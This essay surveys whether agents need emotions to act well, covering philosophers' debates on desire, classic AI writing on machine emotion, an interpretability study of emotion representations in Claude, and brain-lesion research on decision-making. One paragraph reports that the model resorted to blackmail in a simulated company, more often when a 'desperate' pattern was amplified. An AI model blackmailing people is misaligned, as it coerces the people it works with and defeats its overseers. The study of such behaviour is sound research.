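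| What wanting is | Thermostat | Chess program | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | Wants 20°C, unless we require flexibility | Wants to win | Wants to keep her promise |
| A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure | Wants nothing | Wants nothing | Wants to, if she would feel something in other circumstances |
| A judgement that something is good | Wants nothing | Probably wants nothing | Wants to keep her promise |

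People often say that, like Ruth, they did something deliberately without wanting to. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, gives the example of President George H. W. Bush, who said that he hadn't wanted to accept some of the Democrats' demands but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. Bush did want to accept them in the sense that he chose to. Mogensen distinguishes behavioural desire, which is just being motivated to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which also involves some enthusiasm or pleasure at the prospect. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza has a behavioural desire to leave it and an attitudinal desire to eat it.

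### Philosophical Vulcans

In *Reality+* (2022) and *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, who consciously perceive, think and act but have no desires of the ordinary, felt kind and never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They differ from the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who repress their emotions and have intense bouts of them every few years. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but she might spend her life trying to advance science or help the people around her because she judges these things to be important.

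Chalmers doesn't know of any human who is a philosophical Vulcan, though some come part of the way. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of pleasant experiences, so she is at most half a philosophical Vulcan. People with anhedonia, which often accompanies severe depression, feel much less pleasure than others do. They also tend to lose motivation, which might suggest that motivation depends on pleasure, but depression changes many other things too.

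Chalmers uses Vulcans mainly to argue about which beings matter morally, but his argument depends on their having goals. He points out that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "wanting" from "liking" and holds that different brain systems produce them. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve with food in front of them. But if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they lick their lips as other rats do. Electrically stimulating one part of the brain makes rats eat more without showing more signs of enjoyment.

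These experiments are good evidence that wanting something is not the same as enjoying it. They are weaker evidence that a creature that had never been able to enjoy anything could still want things, because the rats started with both systems. Smithies could also say that a rat eating without enjoyment is still disposed to enjoy food at other times. Kant seems to have doubted that Vulcans could be motivated. Chalmers quotes a lecture where Kant said that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would know about every object without being moved by any of them.

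### Whether Vulcans want anything

Smithies accepts that Vulcans could be motivated, but he denies that this amounts to wanting anything. He uses Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. His behaviour isn't a reflex, because he wouldn't press the button if he thought it would set off a bomb. Smithies argues roughly as follows:

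1. Anyone who wants something for its own sake has at least some reason to pursue it.
2. The man has no reason at all to turn on radios.
3. So he doesn't want to turn them on, although he is motivated to do it.
4. What he lacks is any disposition to feel pleased at the thought of a radio being on.
5. Vulcans have no such disposition towards anything, so they want nothing.

Chalmers replies that the man does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do it, though not a very good one. He adds that a Vulcan scientist is different because she thinks her work is important. Smithies answers that if her belief is unjustified, it can't justify what she does. If it is justified, then whatever justifies the belief must also be what justifies her actions. He thinks pleasure can end this regress, because someone can be pleased about a thing for no further reason.

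But a similar argument would show that beliefs alone can never justify a belief about mathematics. Chalmers thinks the usual answers in mathematics also work here, such as that some beliefs need no further support or that beliefs can support one another. That seems right, and pleasure may help less than Smithies thinks. Suppose the thought of a radio playing in an empty house gives the man a pleasant glow. He may now have a reason to turn one on, but the obvious reason is that he would enjoy it, and Smithies says this is not why people pursue what they want for its own sake. Smithies would answer that the glow makes the radio seem good to the man. But the Vulcan's judgement also presents her work as good, so it's unclear why only the glow should count.

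Smithies allows us to imagine Vulcans who are motivated to act in all the ways that people are. If he is right about reasons, we shouldn't say that the Vulcan scientist wants to cure malaria, but she could still work on a vaccine for forty years and change her methods whenever they failed.

Mogensen also thinks that attitudinal desire needs affect, but he denies that affect has to be conscious. A driver who loses control of his car may notice only after it stops that he was terrified and had dug his fingernails into the steering wheel. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman and Berridge, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. They reported no change in how they felt, but the thirsty ones poured and drank more of a lemon-lime drink after the happy faces. Critics suspect that the participants' feelings did change, but too slightly or briefly for them to report.

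If Mogensen is right, a machine could have attitudinal desires without feeling anything. He adds that many theories of emotion involve the monitoring of bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat, so a language model with no body might lack emotions even if it were conscious, although he suspects that these theories may be too closely modelled on animals. A Vulcan with no affect, conscious or unconscious, would have only behavioural desires. But many philosophers think that a company can literally have aims of its own, apart from those of its staff, and a company has no emotions of its own. Mogensen points out that nobody feels sympathy for Samsung, but he is discussing whose life can go well or badly and doesn't deny that Samsung has goals.

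Luke Roelofs takes a position between Chalmers and Smithies. Roelofs thinks motivating consciousness is what matters. This is any experience that presents a person with reasons to act, including pleasure and pain, and perhaps a Vulcan's conscious judgement that somebody needs help. Roelofs is not sure Vulcans are possible, since on some views motivation always involves affect. But if they are possible, they would have motivating consciousness.

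Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, asks why the judgement has to be conscious. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imagined being that functions just as a person does, including making plans and carrying them out, but has no experience. Roelofs answers that zombies mislead us, because they claim to have feelings they don't have. Shepherd replies by imagining the zombie version of a Vulcan, who never claims to feel anything and asks us only to respect her plans and values. He can't find a good reason to say that the conscious Vulcan is motivated in a way that matters and the zombie isn't.

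Shepherd's challenge seems fair, but it shifts the question from emotion to consciousness. Roelofs could insist that only a conscious being really has reasons, but that would exclude zombies because they lack experience, not emotion. If Vulcans are possible, nobody in this debate gives a convincing argument that an agent needs emotion to pursue a goal.

### What emotions do in an agent

An agent might still pursue its goals badly without emotions. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied mental shortcuts, took up this question in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had complained that computer programs of the time pursued only one goal, whereas human thinking involves emotion and almost always serves many motives at once.

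Simon started from the fact that people have many needs but can think carefully about only a few things at a time. They therefore have to know when to stop working on one goal and turn to another. They might stop because they have succeeded, done well enough, run out of time, or failed too often. Simon noticed that ordinary words such as "impatience" and "discouragement" describe some of these ways of stopping.

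An agent also needs to notice when something can't wait. Suppose a woman is doing her accounts when she smells smoke. If she ignored everything else until she finished, she might die in the fire. Simon argued that any such agent needs a way to watch for urgent events in the background, interrupt what it is doing and set a new goal. He thought that emotion is closely connected with this interruption. His examples of what can trigger it were sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that make a person anxious.

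Interruption can also be unhelpful. A student who panics in an exam stops thinking about the questions and gains nothing from it. Simon thought that people usually become less emotional about a situation as they learn to handle it, because they no longer need to stop everything else when it arises.

### Whether machines need them

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher built on this idea in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981). They argued that an intelligent robot would have many motives but limited knowledge and time in a changing world. New motives would arise while it was acting on old ones, and some would have to disturb what it was doing. A robot that kept thinking about a danger it could do nothing about, and so couldn't concentrate on its work, would be in a state much like anxiety.

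Sloman didn't think engineers would have to add an emotion module. He later compared emotions to thrashing, which happens when a computer has too many programs open and spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Thrashing results from how the computer's components work together under heavy load, not from a component installed to produce it.

McCarthy disagreed in *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1995). He accepted that engineers could give a robot something like human emotion, for example by storing a number for its level of fear and letting this number affect what it thought about. But he held that this would take special effort and wouldn't come automatically with intelligence, and he thought it a bad idea. An angry person keeps thinking about the offender and how to hurt him, which may keep out thoughts that would have changed her mind. McCarthy wanted a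 robot to treat avoiding danger as one of its goals and weigh it against the others. He also worried that people, starting with children, would treat visibly sad or angry robots as persons.

A robot on a busy road may not have time to weigh its goals before a lorry hits it, so Sloman was probably right that some events must take over immediately. But a takeover needn't be an emotion. A phone can interrupt a film to announce a call without being alarmed. Sloman's more interesting claim is that a robot could have something like anxiety when many interruptions compete and it can't settle them. How often that would happen depends on how well the robot is designed and how much pressure it is under, so he seems to have shown that robots could have such states, but not that they must.

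Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, that a machine could also do without curiosity. People investigate strange things partly because they enjoy finding out. A machine without this enjoyment could still learn things it hadn't planned to learn by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before acting.

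For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge in 20 minutes or go round by another road in 40. There is a 30% chance that the bridge is closed, and if the robot goes there and has to turn back, the trip will take 60 minutes. If it heads for the bridge without checking, it can expect the trip to take

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 minutes.

If it checks first, it will go round only when the bridge is closed, so it can expect the trip to take

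0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 minutes.

The information is worth 6 minutes, so if checking takes less time than that, the robot should check. It doesn't have to be curious about the bridge to do so.

Curiosity often leads to benefits nobody could have calculated, such as finding treasure under an odd patch of soil. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating. It could then investigate squawking noises in the bathroom every time, and discoloured soil whenever digging took little effort. They treat boredom the same way. A machine choosing among many levers that give different rewards can try several, work out how much the rewards vary, and then stick with the best one, without ever getting tired of a lever.

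They also doubt that a machine without pleasure would choose to acquire it. Like Häggström's paperclip machine, it would judge the change by the goal it already has. A machine that only wanted to make tiny titanium cubes could correctly predict that it would be glad to be happy once it was. But it would also predict that it would then make fewer cubes, so it would not make the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players and is neither happy nor sad. It clearly pursues a goal effectively without emotion, at least if we accept the action-based account of desire. But it is a poor test of Simon's theory, because it has one goal and fixed rules, and no emergencies interrupt the game. Calculating the exact value of a piece of information is rarely practical, because the calculation takes time too. A busy machine would need short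 cuts for quickly deciding what deserves attention, and some of these might function much like curiosity or fear. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. They don't predict that every AI will calculate coldly, and they think language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted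 the average over all the emotions. The result was a pattern typical of that emotion.

They then checked that these patterns weren't just responses to emotional words. One test varied the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The strength of the emotion patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

Next they tested whether the patterns were related to the model's choices. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from helpful to harmful, and asked the model which of two it would prefer, "A" or "B". They tested every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, and used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity.

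Elo scores come from chess, where they rank players by whom they have beaten. Only the difference between two scores matters. On the standard chess scale, if one player's score is *d* points higher than another's, her expected share of the points in their games is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two players with equal scores can each expect half the points, while a player whose score is 200 higher can expect about 76%. Here the activities are the players, and an activity wins when the model chooses it. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

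To see whether the emotion patterns matched these choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the patterns while it processed the description. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that strongly activated the "hostile" pattern tended to score low (−0.74).

A correlation alone doesn't show that the patterns affect the choices. So the researchers divided the activities into two halves and artificially strengthened one emotion pattern while the model processed one half. Strengthening "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard scale, if two activities had been equally popular, the model would choose the altered one about 77% of the time after the first change and about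 15% after the second. Across the 35 emotions tested, the more closely an emotion had matched the model's original choices, the more strengthening it tended to change them, with a correlation of 0.85.

The patterns also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that it did so in 22% of runs normally, in 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and in none when they did the reverse.

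This is strong evidence that the patterns influence what the model writes, but it is less clear that they give the model anything like a motive. Strengthening "blissful" while the model reads about spreadsheets might work like adding the word "delightful" to the description, which changes what the model takes the activity to be. The choices were also forced and hypothetical. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when doing well would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly, so these scores may not show how hard a model would work for anything.

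Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call functional emotions, which are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They say that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything, and that its mechanisms may be quite different from those in a human brain. The representations mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing at that moment. They don't by themselves track how Claude, or anyone else in the conversation, feels over time, though the model can look back at earlier text to work this out. The researchers also don't claim that emotions are special, since a model trained on human writing presumably represents hunger and tiredness too. They warn that a model trained not to express emotion might keep the internal representations and learn to conceal them.

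### Whether these are emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They say emotions have two main functions, interpreting situations and reorganising the mind to deal with them, and they doubt that Claude's patterns fully perform either. They don't base this objection on Claude's lack of a body or feelings.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model picks up the emotional significance of a conversation somewhat as people do. But they point out that the same event frightens one person and excites another, and that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. A pattern that is always the same for fear therefore seems to them more like knowing what "fear" means than being afraid. This objection seems fairly weak. Even if human fear varies in the brain, that doesn't mean every possible kind of fear must,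 and Goldenberg and Gross also say that emotions don't have to take any specific physical form.

Goldenberg and Gross have a better objection, which is that emotions reorganise how a person thinks and acts. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster and she gets ready to run, and these changes last until the danger has passed. According to Goldenberg and Gross, nothing like this happens in Claude. Each step of its processing has the same fixed structure, and an emotion pattern affects the next word just as any other feature of the text does. They may be right, but they also say that the study mainly measured the model's output. Finding out whether strengthening "afraid" makes the model attend more to threats for the rest of a conversation would take further experiments. They say they would accept that a language model had emotions if its emotion patterns caused lasting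 changes of this kind across several parts of its processing.

Zare reaches a similar conclusion in *Functional Emotion Without Character* by asking what it takes for a pattern in a model to represent something. Changing a model's emotion patterns changes its behaviour, so the model clearly uses them. But nobody has shown that these patterns affect attention, memory and readiness to act together, as human emotions do. Nor has anyone systematically tested whether an emotion pattern stays the same when researchers reword a text without changing its meaning.

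Even if Claude's patterns count as emotions, they may exist only because Claude learnt to predict human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's mood will predict the next sentence better. The model probably also draws on what it has learnt about people when it plays a helpful assistant. The study therefore doesn't show that every possible AI would need emotions. AlphaZero learnt chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so it had no such reason to represent anyone's mood.

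## How impaired emotion changes people's choices

To learn how well people choose without emotion, researchers can study patients who have lost some of their emotions through brain damage. The neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985. Their patient, whom they called EVR, was a successful accountant who developed a brain tumour at 35. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage that included his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that plays a part in emotion and in judging what things are worth.

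EVR could still reason. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intelligence and memory were above average, and he did very well on many psychological tests. Yet he divorced twice in two years and drifted from job to job. Despite warnings from his family and friends, he also put all his savings into a house-building business with a former colleague whom their company had fired, and he went bankrupt.

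He had a different kind of trouble with small decisions, such as choosing a restaurant. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the original report, which describes how he could spend hours discussing each restaurant's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management. He would then drive round to see how busy they were, and still couldn't decide.

EVR risked his savings too readily but thought about dinner for too long. These failings are almost opposites, so anyone who blames them on a loss of emotion has to explain how it could cause both. Without that explanation, his case doesn't show that a purely logical agent would choose badly or not at all.

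### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain this ("somatic" means bodily). When something turns out badly, a person's body reacts, for example with a tight stomach or a faster heartbeat. The vmPFC learns to connect the reaction with that kind of situation. When the person later considers a similar option, the reaction returns and marks the option as bad. *Unconscious knowledge* describes the idea as a scientific way of expressing what people call a gut feeling. Damasio thinks markers can also work without the person noticing them.

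Suppose a woman's cousin asks her for a loan after failing to repay the last one. She has a sinking feeling before she has worked anything out, so she drops the idea and thinks about other ways to help him. Without markers, she would have to examine the loan as carefully as every other option, and nothing would make the danger stand out. This could explain why EVR took so long to choose restaurants and why he ignored the warnings about his business partner.

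On this account, emotion narrows down what a person has to reason about and gives some considerations more force, but it doesn't replace reasoning. A patient whom Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested fits this fairly well. *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection* reports that he could consider the future consequences of a decision and predict the likely outcome, but had difficulty choosing an option or carrying it out.

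The role of the body is more doubtful. Damasio gave the example of a squirrel that sees a cat, is jolted by its own bodily reaction and runs, without calculating costs and benefits. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, argues that there is overwhelming evidence against bodily reactions playing an important part in producing emotions. Damasio's theory partly allows for this, because he proposed that the brain can often skip the body and simulate the reaction in an "as-if" loop. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if researchers find no bodily reaction before a decision, a defender can say that the brain was simulating one.

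### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group used the Iowa Gambling Task to observe bad decisions in the laboratory. A player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some play money, but some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ or when the game will end.

| Deck | Every card wins | Losses | Average result per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | Frequent | Loses $25 |
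| Second | $100 | Rare but very large | Loses $25 |
| Third | $50 | Frequent but small | Gains $25 |
| Fourth | $50 | Rarer and larger than in the third | Gains $25 |

Healthy players gradually learned to prefer the $50 decks. Patients with vmPFC damage kept taking more cards from the $100 decks, although some could say correctly which decks were bad. The researchers also measured tiny changes in sweating by passing a weak current across the skin. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more before taking a card from a bad deck, but the patients didn't.

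In 1997, Damasio and his colleagues made a bolder claim about the healthy players. They had stopped the game every ten cards to ask people what they knew and how they felt about it. They concluded that people began to favor the good decks before they knew which ones were good, so unconscious markers must have been guiding them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague to draw out hunches people weren't sure of. So they asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay on average, and say which one they would choose if they had to stick with it for the rest of the game. They asked after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time, most students favoured one of the decks that had paid best so far. Their answers were better than their choices, and nearly everyone who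 was choosing well could give estimates that justified the choice.

This doesn't prove that the students acted on what they knew. Maia and McClelland admit that people might work out an answer only when asked. But if people already have the knowledge, the experiment gives no reason to assume that an unconscious feeling guides their choices.

The sweating is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the original game, the bad decks also vary more from card to card. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group suggested that sweating might mark a bad option in one game and a good one in the other. If so, the player would need another signal to know which kind of option the sweating marked.

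Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured sweating. That is true, but Maia and McClelland didn't need to do either, because the dispute was about what healthy people know.

#### A simpler explanation of the patients

Maia and McClelland also proposed a different explanation for the patients' losses. One of the $100 decks begins with nine cards that win $100 and lose nothing. Someone who keeps choosing it is $900 up when the tenth card costs her $1,250. She then has to abandon the deck that had been best until then, and people with vmPFC damage may find that hard.

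Several experiments support this. In one, patients with damage in this part of the brain learnt to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. Then the experimenters swapped the rewards. The patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the old pattern. In another, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people.

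That result is strong evidence against the idea that they had lost a general ability to sense a bad bet, since they would have needed this ability just as much with the reordered cards. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence point out in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that the evidence for Damasio's theory comes largely from this one game.

The patients who kept touching the wrong pattern presumably wanted the points and knew how to get them. Their beliefs weren't contradictory, and more knowledge wouldn't have helped them. They failed at instrumental rationality because they didn't do what would get them what they wanted. Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis can say that emotion normally connects such knowledge with action, but the experiment would have had the same result if the missing connection had nothing to do with emotion.

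### Going in circles and changing one's mind

Gambling tasks test several abilities at once, because players have to learn the odds, remember losses and decide how much risk to accept. Henri-Bhargava (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, recommends simpler choices, such as chocolate or vanilla, which involve no risk and depend on which option a person likes better. Researchers can then check whether the person's preferences are consistent.

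Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, did this with real food. They used a rule from economics that tests whether a fixed ranking of the options can explain a person's choices. For example, on Monday crisps cost £2 a packet and juice costs £1 a carton. A man spends £9 on four packets and one carton, when he could have bought one packet and three cartons for £5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he spends £7 on one packet and three cartons, when four packets and one carton would have cost £6. Each day he paid extra for the basket he turned down on the other day, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains his choices.

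People with vmPFC damage broke this rule more often than others. Camille and colleagues concluded that the region is critical for choosing what one values most. On this evidence alone, Damasio's patients would support the strong claim that damage to brain regions involved in emotion destroys consistency in people's choices.

But the man in the shop might have preferences that really conflict, or he might just have fancied crisps on Monday and juice on Tuesday. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) found a way to tell these two possibilities apart.

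Lena and Omar, two hypothetical concertgoers, each choose Adele over Beyoncé, Beyoncé over Celine Dion, and then Dion over Adele. Both have chosen in a circle. They are then offered each pair fifteen times. Lena makes the same three choices every time, so her preferences are circular. Omar chooses Adele over Beyoncé, Beyoncé over Dion, and Adele over Dion twelve times each. He ranks them Adele, Beyoncé, Dion but sometimes departs from that order, as he happened to do the first time. If his choices vary independently, he will choose in a circle in about one of every six runs through the three pairs.

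Yu and colleagues used a test that Lena fails and Omar passes. It assumes that a person always chooses according to some ranking, but may use different rankings on different occasions. For any three options, the proportions of times she chooses one over another must then satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

In any single ranking, each term is 1 if the ranking contains that preference and 0 if it doesn't. If the first two terms are both 1, the ranking puts A above B and B above C, so it also puts A above C. The third term is then 1 as well, and subtracting it leaves a total of 1. Since no single ranking can total more than 1, no mixture of rankings can average more than 1. Lena's total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and Omar's is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8.

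The researchers tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose from pairs of artworks, chocolate bar brands or gambles. The researchers used pairs shown only once to count how often people went against their own overall ranking, and pairs shown fifteen times for the stricter test.

| Group | Choices against their own ranking | Failures of the stricter test |
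|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 9.9% | 0 of 39 |
| Other frontal damage | 9.1% | 1 of 30 |
| Healthy | 5.7% | 5 of 60 |

The patients made circular choices more often than healthy people, as earlier studies had found. But none of the patients significantly failed the stricter test, while a few healthy people did. Like Omar, the patients had an order of preference but followed it less consistently.

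The test is hard to pass by luck, because only about 5% of possible choice patterns satisfy the inequalities. But 13 patients is a small group, and one of them came close to failing on the gambles. Yu and colleagues had also picked items of nearly equal value, and someone who wavers between two chocolate bars they like about equally loses almost nothing.

A trader who charged a dollar for every swap could profit from Omar's wavering, as well as from Lena, by waiting for him to change his mind. Wavering also fits EVR better than circular preferences would. If the restaurant that seemed best at six o'clock seems second best at ten past, a person can go on comparing for a long time. Two other findings may help to explain EVR's behavior. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, review evidence that these frontal regions are important for judging value when the options are complex.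 Noonan, Chau and colleagues, in *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, found that patients with damage near the midline were more easily distracted by irrelevant options. Choosing a restaurant could be hard for both reasons, since each has a menu, a price, an atmosphere and a seating plan to judge, and other restaurants can distract from the comparison.

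Messimeris and colleagues, who reviewed the wider research, describe the effects of vmPFC damage on consistency as small when they appear at all. Most patients with this damage still make decisions readily. EVR became famous partly because he was so unusual.

### Patients who did better than healthy people

If emotion sometimes misleads people, as the popular picture of Spock assumes, losing some of it should occasionally help. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) report an example in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*. Their patient MJ, aged 59, had damage to both sides of the vmPFC from an assault 29 years earlier.

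He played a game in which he chose red or blue 160 times and bet between £1 and £20 on each choice. Each colour had either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, and these chances changed every dozen turns or so. Sometimes both colours were good and sometimes both were bad, so a player had to judge how much to bet as well as which colour to pick. A £20 bet on a good colour gained £8 on average. When both colours were bad, the best a player could do was bet £1 and lose 40p on average.

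MJ won £114. The 33 healthy people won about £14 on average, and none of them won as much as he did. He bet high at the right times, though he didn't pick the winning colour significantly more often than they did. Healthy people tended to repeat the size of their last bet, even when they had switched colours, and MJ did this less.

The same man who can be unusually rational in the game may need more than half an hour to choose from a menu. In the game, he had two colours to choose from and one measure of success, whereas a menu has many dishes and no agreed way to score them.

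The experiment doesn't show that less emotion makes people better gamblers. Sixteen patients with damage on one side of the brain were also less influenced by their previous bets, yet they won only about £8 on average. MJ also still has emotions. He loses his temper over very little, sometimes for up to an hour, and afterwards wonders why he was so upset. He did normally on the Iowa Gambling Task, which patients like him are expected to fail. Manohar and colleagues add that a blow to the head can do damage that scans don't show, and that MJ had had decades to adapt.

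Baba Shiv and colleagues had earlier studied investment in people with damage to various brain areas involved in emotion. According to Manohar and colleagues, the patients could accept or refuse gambles that were favourable on average. Healthy people often refused, especially after a loss, while the patients kept betting and won more. If each round offers an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $1.50, the average gain is 25 cents, so a player who sits out a round because a loss upset them gives up an average of 25 cents.

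Someone who isn't put off by losses will do well in favourable gambles like these and badly in the Iowa game, where the tempting decks lose money overall. Shiv's patients may therefore have done well because they kept betting after losses, not because they judged bets better than anyone else.

#### Dementia and the Allais choices

A third study concerns consistency rather than winnings. In *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* (2014), Bertoux, Cova and colleagues tested 14 people with a form of dementia that changes personality and usually affects the vmPFC. These patients correctly recognised only 40% of emotions in faces, compared with 87.5% for a group with Alzheimer's disease.

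The participants made pairs of imaginary investment choices. In one pair, the first choice was between a certain $10,000 and a 90% chance of $15,000. The second made each payoff a tenth as likely, offering a 10% chance of $10,000 or a 9% chance of $15,000. Anyone who follows the independence axiom chooses the same amount both times. Healthy people and the Alzheimer's patients tended to show the Allais pattern, choosing the smaller amount only when it was certain. The patients with frontotemporal dementia showed this pattern much less.

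Bertoux and colleagues expected this because they thought the Allais pattern came from anticipating regret, and that these patients would feel none. But when they showed people what the other investment would have paid, the patients' satisfaction ratings changed about as much as everyone else's. The researchers suggest that the patients may feel regret after a choice but fail to foresee it, or that they may only know how a disappointed person is supposed to answer.

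If they do fail to foresee regret, their consistency isn't much of an achievement, because they would be following the axiom by overlooking something they will mind later. A healthy person who takes the sure $10,000 because she knows how she would feel about losing it has considered more of what matters to her than they have. Decision theorists who count regret as part of the outcome would say she hasn't broken any rule.

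Someone choosing at random would show no Allais pattern, so random choice could also explain the dementia patients' results. To check this, the researchers included easy choices in which one option was clearly better. With possible gains, the dementia patients chose the better option 75% of the time, about as often as the others. With possible losses, they chose it 61% of the time, compared with 74% for the healthy group and 81% for the Alzheimer's patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed some extra randomness.

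The effects of this dementia differ between tasks, so it doesn't simply make people bold or calculating. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients often do badly on the Iowa task by taking too many risks, though results vary. Patients were too cautious in another game, in which players earn money for each puff of air they pump into a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. They stopped early and, unlike healthy players, didn't learn how far they could go.

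### Wanting, liking and getting started

Unlike these patients, people with auto-activation deficit hardly act at all unless someone prompts them. French neurologists described the condition in the 1980s. It usually results from damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Left alone, a patient may sit in a chair for most of the day and, if asked, say that nothing was on his mind. Yet he can answer questions and solve problems sensibly, and if his wife suggests a walk, he gets up and goes.

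Experiments on effort show something similar. Most people try harder for a bigger reward. Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC damage somewhat reduces this difference in effort, while damage to certain parts of the basal ganglia removes it.

These patients come closer than EVR to an intelligence with nothing to prompt it to think or act. Reasoning doesn't seem to start by itself in people, and a person can keep the ability to reason while losing whatever normally puts it to use. It is harder to say whether they lost emotion or something else. Many of them also show little feeling, so the two losses often occur together. But a spoken suggestion is enough to get such a patient moving, and it seems unlikely to restore his emotions, even briefly.

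In Kent Berridge's experiments, rats that had lost their dopamine still liked rewards but no longer wanted them. He and Terry Robinson have argued that addiction, by contrast, can make people crave a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

People with vmPFC damage can also keep choosing something after their enjoyment of it has faded. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients ate one food until they had had enough of it. They then rated its pleasantness as healthy people did, but kept choosing the action that earned them more of it. These patients had the feeling but it didn't guide their choices, which conflicts with the simplest reading of Damasio's theory, that patients choose badly because a feeling is missing.

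Other research also suggests that vmPFC damage leaves much of people's pleasure intact. In one study, patients reported being less happy. But in a larger study of war veterans, those with damage on both sides reported no more loss of pleasure than others. In a gambling experiment, patients enjoyed winning money as much as healthy people did. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that activity in the region may track pleasure without producing it.

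### From injured brains to other minds

That conclusion complicates using these patients as evidence about emotion. Researchers usually select them by where the damage is, then assume that their emotions are impaired. Some of their emotions often are, but MJ has rages, the dementia patients reported regret, and many people with vmPFC damage enjoy winning. Nobody has tested an adult with no emotions at all, and it isn't clear that such a person could survive long enough to take part.

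The damage may also affect learning, memory or attention, any of which could make choices worse. MJ, for example, has considerable difficulty remembering lists of words. With only one patient in one study and thirteen in another, it is hard to separate these effects, and a few unusual people can change the result.

Even if better studies showed that people can't choose well without emotion, it wouldn't follow that nothing can. A car built with a clutch won't pull away properly without it, but electric cars usually have no clutch and drive well. Removing a part shows what it did in that machine. To learn whether every machine needs it, we would have to know what job it did and whether anything else could do it.

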